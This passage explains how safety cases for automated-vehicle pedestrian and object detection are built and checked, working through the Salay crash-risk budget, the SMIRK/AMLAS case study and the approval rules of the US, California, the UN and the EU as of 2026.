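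Developers have no complete definition of a pedestrian, so they write partial specifications. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote one for a component that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The component's accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, and must differ by no more than 2% between cities and the countryside. It must also be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the component decides five times a second, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The ten-hour limit allows only one, unless a long run of errors counts as one. The example is only a proof of concept, but it shows that even precise requirements need to be checked against each other.

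UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is an American standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it. It also requires independent assessment, and measurements during use to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. It sets no particular road test or maximum crash rate. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. The lists make it harder to forget a hazard that other engineers have already met, but they cannot include hazards that nobody has thought of.

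### From a crash rate to a missed frame

A common weakness in safety cases is the gap between a claim about the car and a test of the detector. One published template that Salay and colleagues discuss has a limit on crashes per million miles at the top and the share of images in which a detector identifies traffic lights at the bottom, with nothing to connect them. *The missing link* supplies such a connection. Its top claim is a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception, assuming that everything else in the car works as designed. This limit serves as a risk budget, which engineers divide among hazards such as turning left across traffic or approaching a stopped car. For each hazard,

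crash limit = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate after misperception

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate is how often the detector then makes a dangerous series of errors, and the last term is how often such a series leads to a crash.

Salay and colleagues analyze one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a lidar detector called PointPillars. The automated vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. Using simulation and physics, they showed that losing the stopped car for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, at the worst moment makes a collision unavoidable. The tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a dangerous series of misses lasts at least 14 frames. The longest approach to the stopped car lasts 55 frames.

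| Link in the argument | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the car ahead in one frame | 6.7%, or 11.0% in crowded scenes | Tests on 1,479 ordinary and 67 crowded frames |
| It misses 14 or more of 55 frames | 0.001%, or 0.2% in crowded scenes | Calculation that treats misses as independent |
| The same for all approaches together | 0.01% | At most 4.3% of approaches are crowded |
| A crash follows | 100% | Cautious assumption |
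| The car approaches a stopped car | Once every 500 metres | Assumption of one at every junction |

Multiplying the last three rows gives an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The average human rate given earlier, 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, is about one per 490,000 kilometres. The limit is therefore roughly 100 times too high to show that the detector is as safe as a human driver. The true rate may be far lower because several steps in the calculation are deliberately cautious.

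More test data from crowded scenes could lower the calculated risk. These scenes account for 89% of it, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in ordinary scenes (4.5% against 5.2%). Their limit is high because the test included only 67 crowded frames. With 1,479 such frames and the same miss rate, the overall limit would fall to about one crash in 44,000 kilometres.

The weakest assumption is that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues accept is wrong for unusual cars. If the detector missed the same 5.2% of cars in every frame, about one approach in 19 would be dangerous instead of at most one in 10,000. Engineers therefore need recordings of whole approaches, including some to unusual vehicles.

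The top claim also needs an estimate for hazards missing from the list. Salay and colleagues suggest using a government catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and allowing for the remaining 0.6%. As they state, this assumes that data on human crashes also apply to automated cars. The human filter described earlier makes that assumption doubtful.

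Retraining the detector changes only the figures at the bottom of the safety case. Engineers can rerun the same tests and recalculate the rest, which makes a safety case practical for software that changes often. However, the old tests may miss a new weakness.

### A complete safety case for a very small world

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator, and published its software, data and safety case. Radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects anything that differs too much from the training images, using the compress-and-rebuild method described earlier. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes.

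The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning. AMLAS has six stages, in which engineers define the scope, write the safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data that its developers have not used, and test it in the complete system. Each stage ends with its own argument, and together the stages produce 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

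SMIRK's ODD covers a simple country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, green fields on both sides and clean sensors. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Borg and colleagues excluded people sitting or lying on the road. All the pedestrians in the data are drawn from a set of eight human figures, and the only objects the system must learn to ignore are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

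These exclusions made a complete case possible. Many of SMIRK's requirements come from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), who planned for real British roads in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. Their data had to include a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, and nobody can say exactly what is sufficient. SMIRK's ODD had only eight types of pedestrian, so Borg and colleagues could require all of them instead.

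The final check used figures that had played no part in training: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

| Measure | Required | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 80 m with a correct detection | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
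| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Their written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but their results use a limit of 3%. The finished system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The monitor prevented false detections by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids, but it also added 2,762 missed pedestrians, 92% of them in images of the construction worker. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The average doesn't show this because SMIRK detected the woman and the child much more reliably. Borg and colleagues checked the results for children separately, but not the worker's results at close range. Once the monitor rejects an object,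 that object stays rejected, so a single error can affect a whole encounter.

With the complete system, the car began to brake in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the worker, and in none of the 13 with a geometric shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice, when the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Both counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of features so that every pair of feature values appeared at least once.

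SMIRK shows that engineers can connect requirements, data and tests from beginning to end, but it is weak evidence that they can do the same for a city street. Borg and colleagues point out that their simulator contains almost nothing that could be mistaken for a person, whereas a real street has posters, mannequins and many other things that could be.

### Approval in late 2026

Regulators differ in whether they examine such an argument before a car goes on the road.

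| Regime | Who decides before deployment | Evidence about perception required in advance |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer, by certifying its own cars | None specific to an automated driving system (ADS) |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), by permit | A description of the ODD, a summary of testing, and the company's statement that the car is safe |
| UN regulation, not yet in force | A national approval authority | A safety case, an audit of safety management, and tests in simulation, on a track and on roads |
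| European Union | A national approval authority or its technical service | Documents and tests showing that the car detects and responds to what it meets in its ODD |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems (ADSs) was in force in May. A company whose vehicle does not meet the ordinary standards must ask for an exemption, as Zoox did for its robotaxi. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists that exemption along with plans for new federal guidance on ADSs. Apart from exemptions, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after deployment, through investigations and recalls. This lets companies improve their cars quickly,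 but a regulator may first learn of a weakness from an incident on a public road.

California also requires a permit before automated vehicles can operate on public roads, but its permit rules set no maximum rate of missed pedestrians. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring a safety case as well. It can restrict a permit it has already granted, as it did after Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes.

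The UN's vehicle forum adopted two versions of worldwide rules for ADSs in June 2026. One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, including EU members and Japan. These countries recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month. However, a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the binding regulation, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth object.

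Under both versions, an ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft template relies on a safety case instead of one fixed measure of performance. The manufacturer so proposes how well its detector must work and gives its reasons, and the authority judges whether they are good enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that officials were still drafting advice in the spring on what counts as evidence. Without clear advice, one authority may accept a case that another would reject, and other countries would then accept the more lenient decision through mutual recognition.

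The EU's own rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this from road driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to rely on other evidence too. The rules originally allowed only small production series, but a 2026 amendment made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking. According to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian website about EU law, this called for extra technical requirements and tests in selected scenarios. Valet parking is a sensible place to start, since a slow car in a car park meets fewer kinds of scene and can stop within a few metres.

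### When a safety case is convincing but wrong

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they may look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. *The Nimrod Review*, an official inquiry published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards. Those preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

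The argument in a safety case can also be valid but rest on a false assumption. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, which is a reasonable simplification in a research example. In a real car, that assumption would repeat the omission in Uber's 2018 system, which did not account for pedestrians crossing elsewhere.

Independent assessment is one remedy, because outsiders have less reason to believe the conclusion. But assessors mostly see evidence that the manufacturer has selected, and they can miss problems. Engineers who had not developed SMIRK's network tested it, reviewers inspected the requirements and data plans in two formal rounds, and a journal reviewed the paper, but the conflict between the 1% and 3% limits remained.

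Monitoring cars in use gives evidence that nobody selected in advance. It works best for the lower-level claims in a safety case. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector makes a dangerous series of errors on at most one in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car. If 4,000 cars each make 50 such approaches a day, the claim allows about 20 dangerous series a day. A count of 100 on the first day would refute it, probably long before there were enough crashes to show a problem. Software in the cars could do much of the counting, because a car has usually detected the vehicle ahead by the time it stops, and the software can then check earlier frames for misses. This check does not work for objects that the car never detects, and monitoring finds weaknesses only after the public has been exposed to them.

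Both remedies depend on claims that someone could show to be false. Salay and colleagues quote a 2021 framework from the self-driving lorry company Aurora, which claims that "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design." An assessor can disagree with that, but no measurement would show it to be false. A numerical claim is easier to challenge. Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres because, they say, a car doing 60 km/h needs about that distance to stop comfortably. At the braking rate they assume, it needs only 25 metres plus the distance covered before braking starts. The error is on the safe side, and a reader can find it because the paper gives the figures.

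Publication would let more people look for such errors, but companies have reasons to avoid it. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, even for a system that works only in a simulator. The project had to remove most of the information about which partner had done what.
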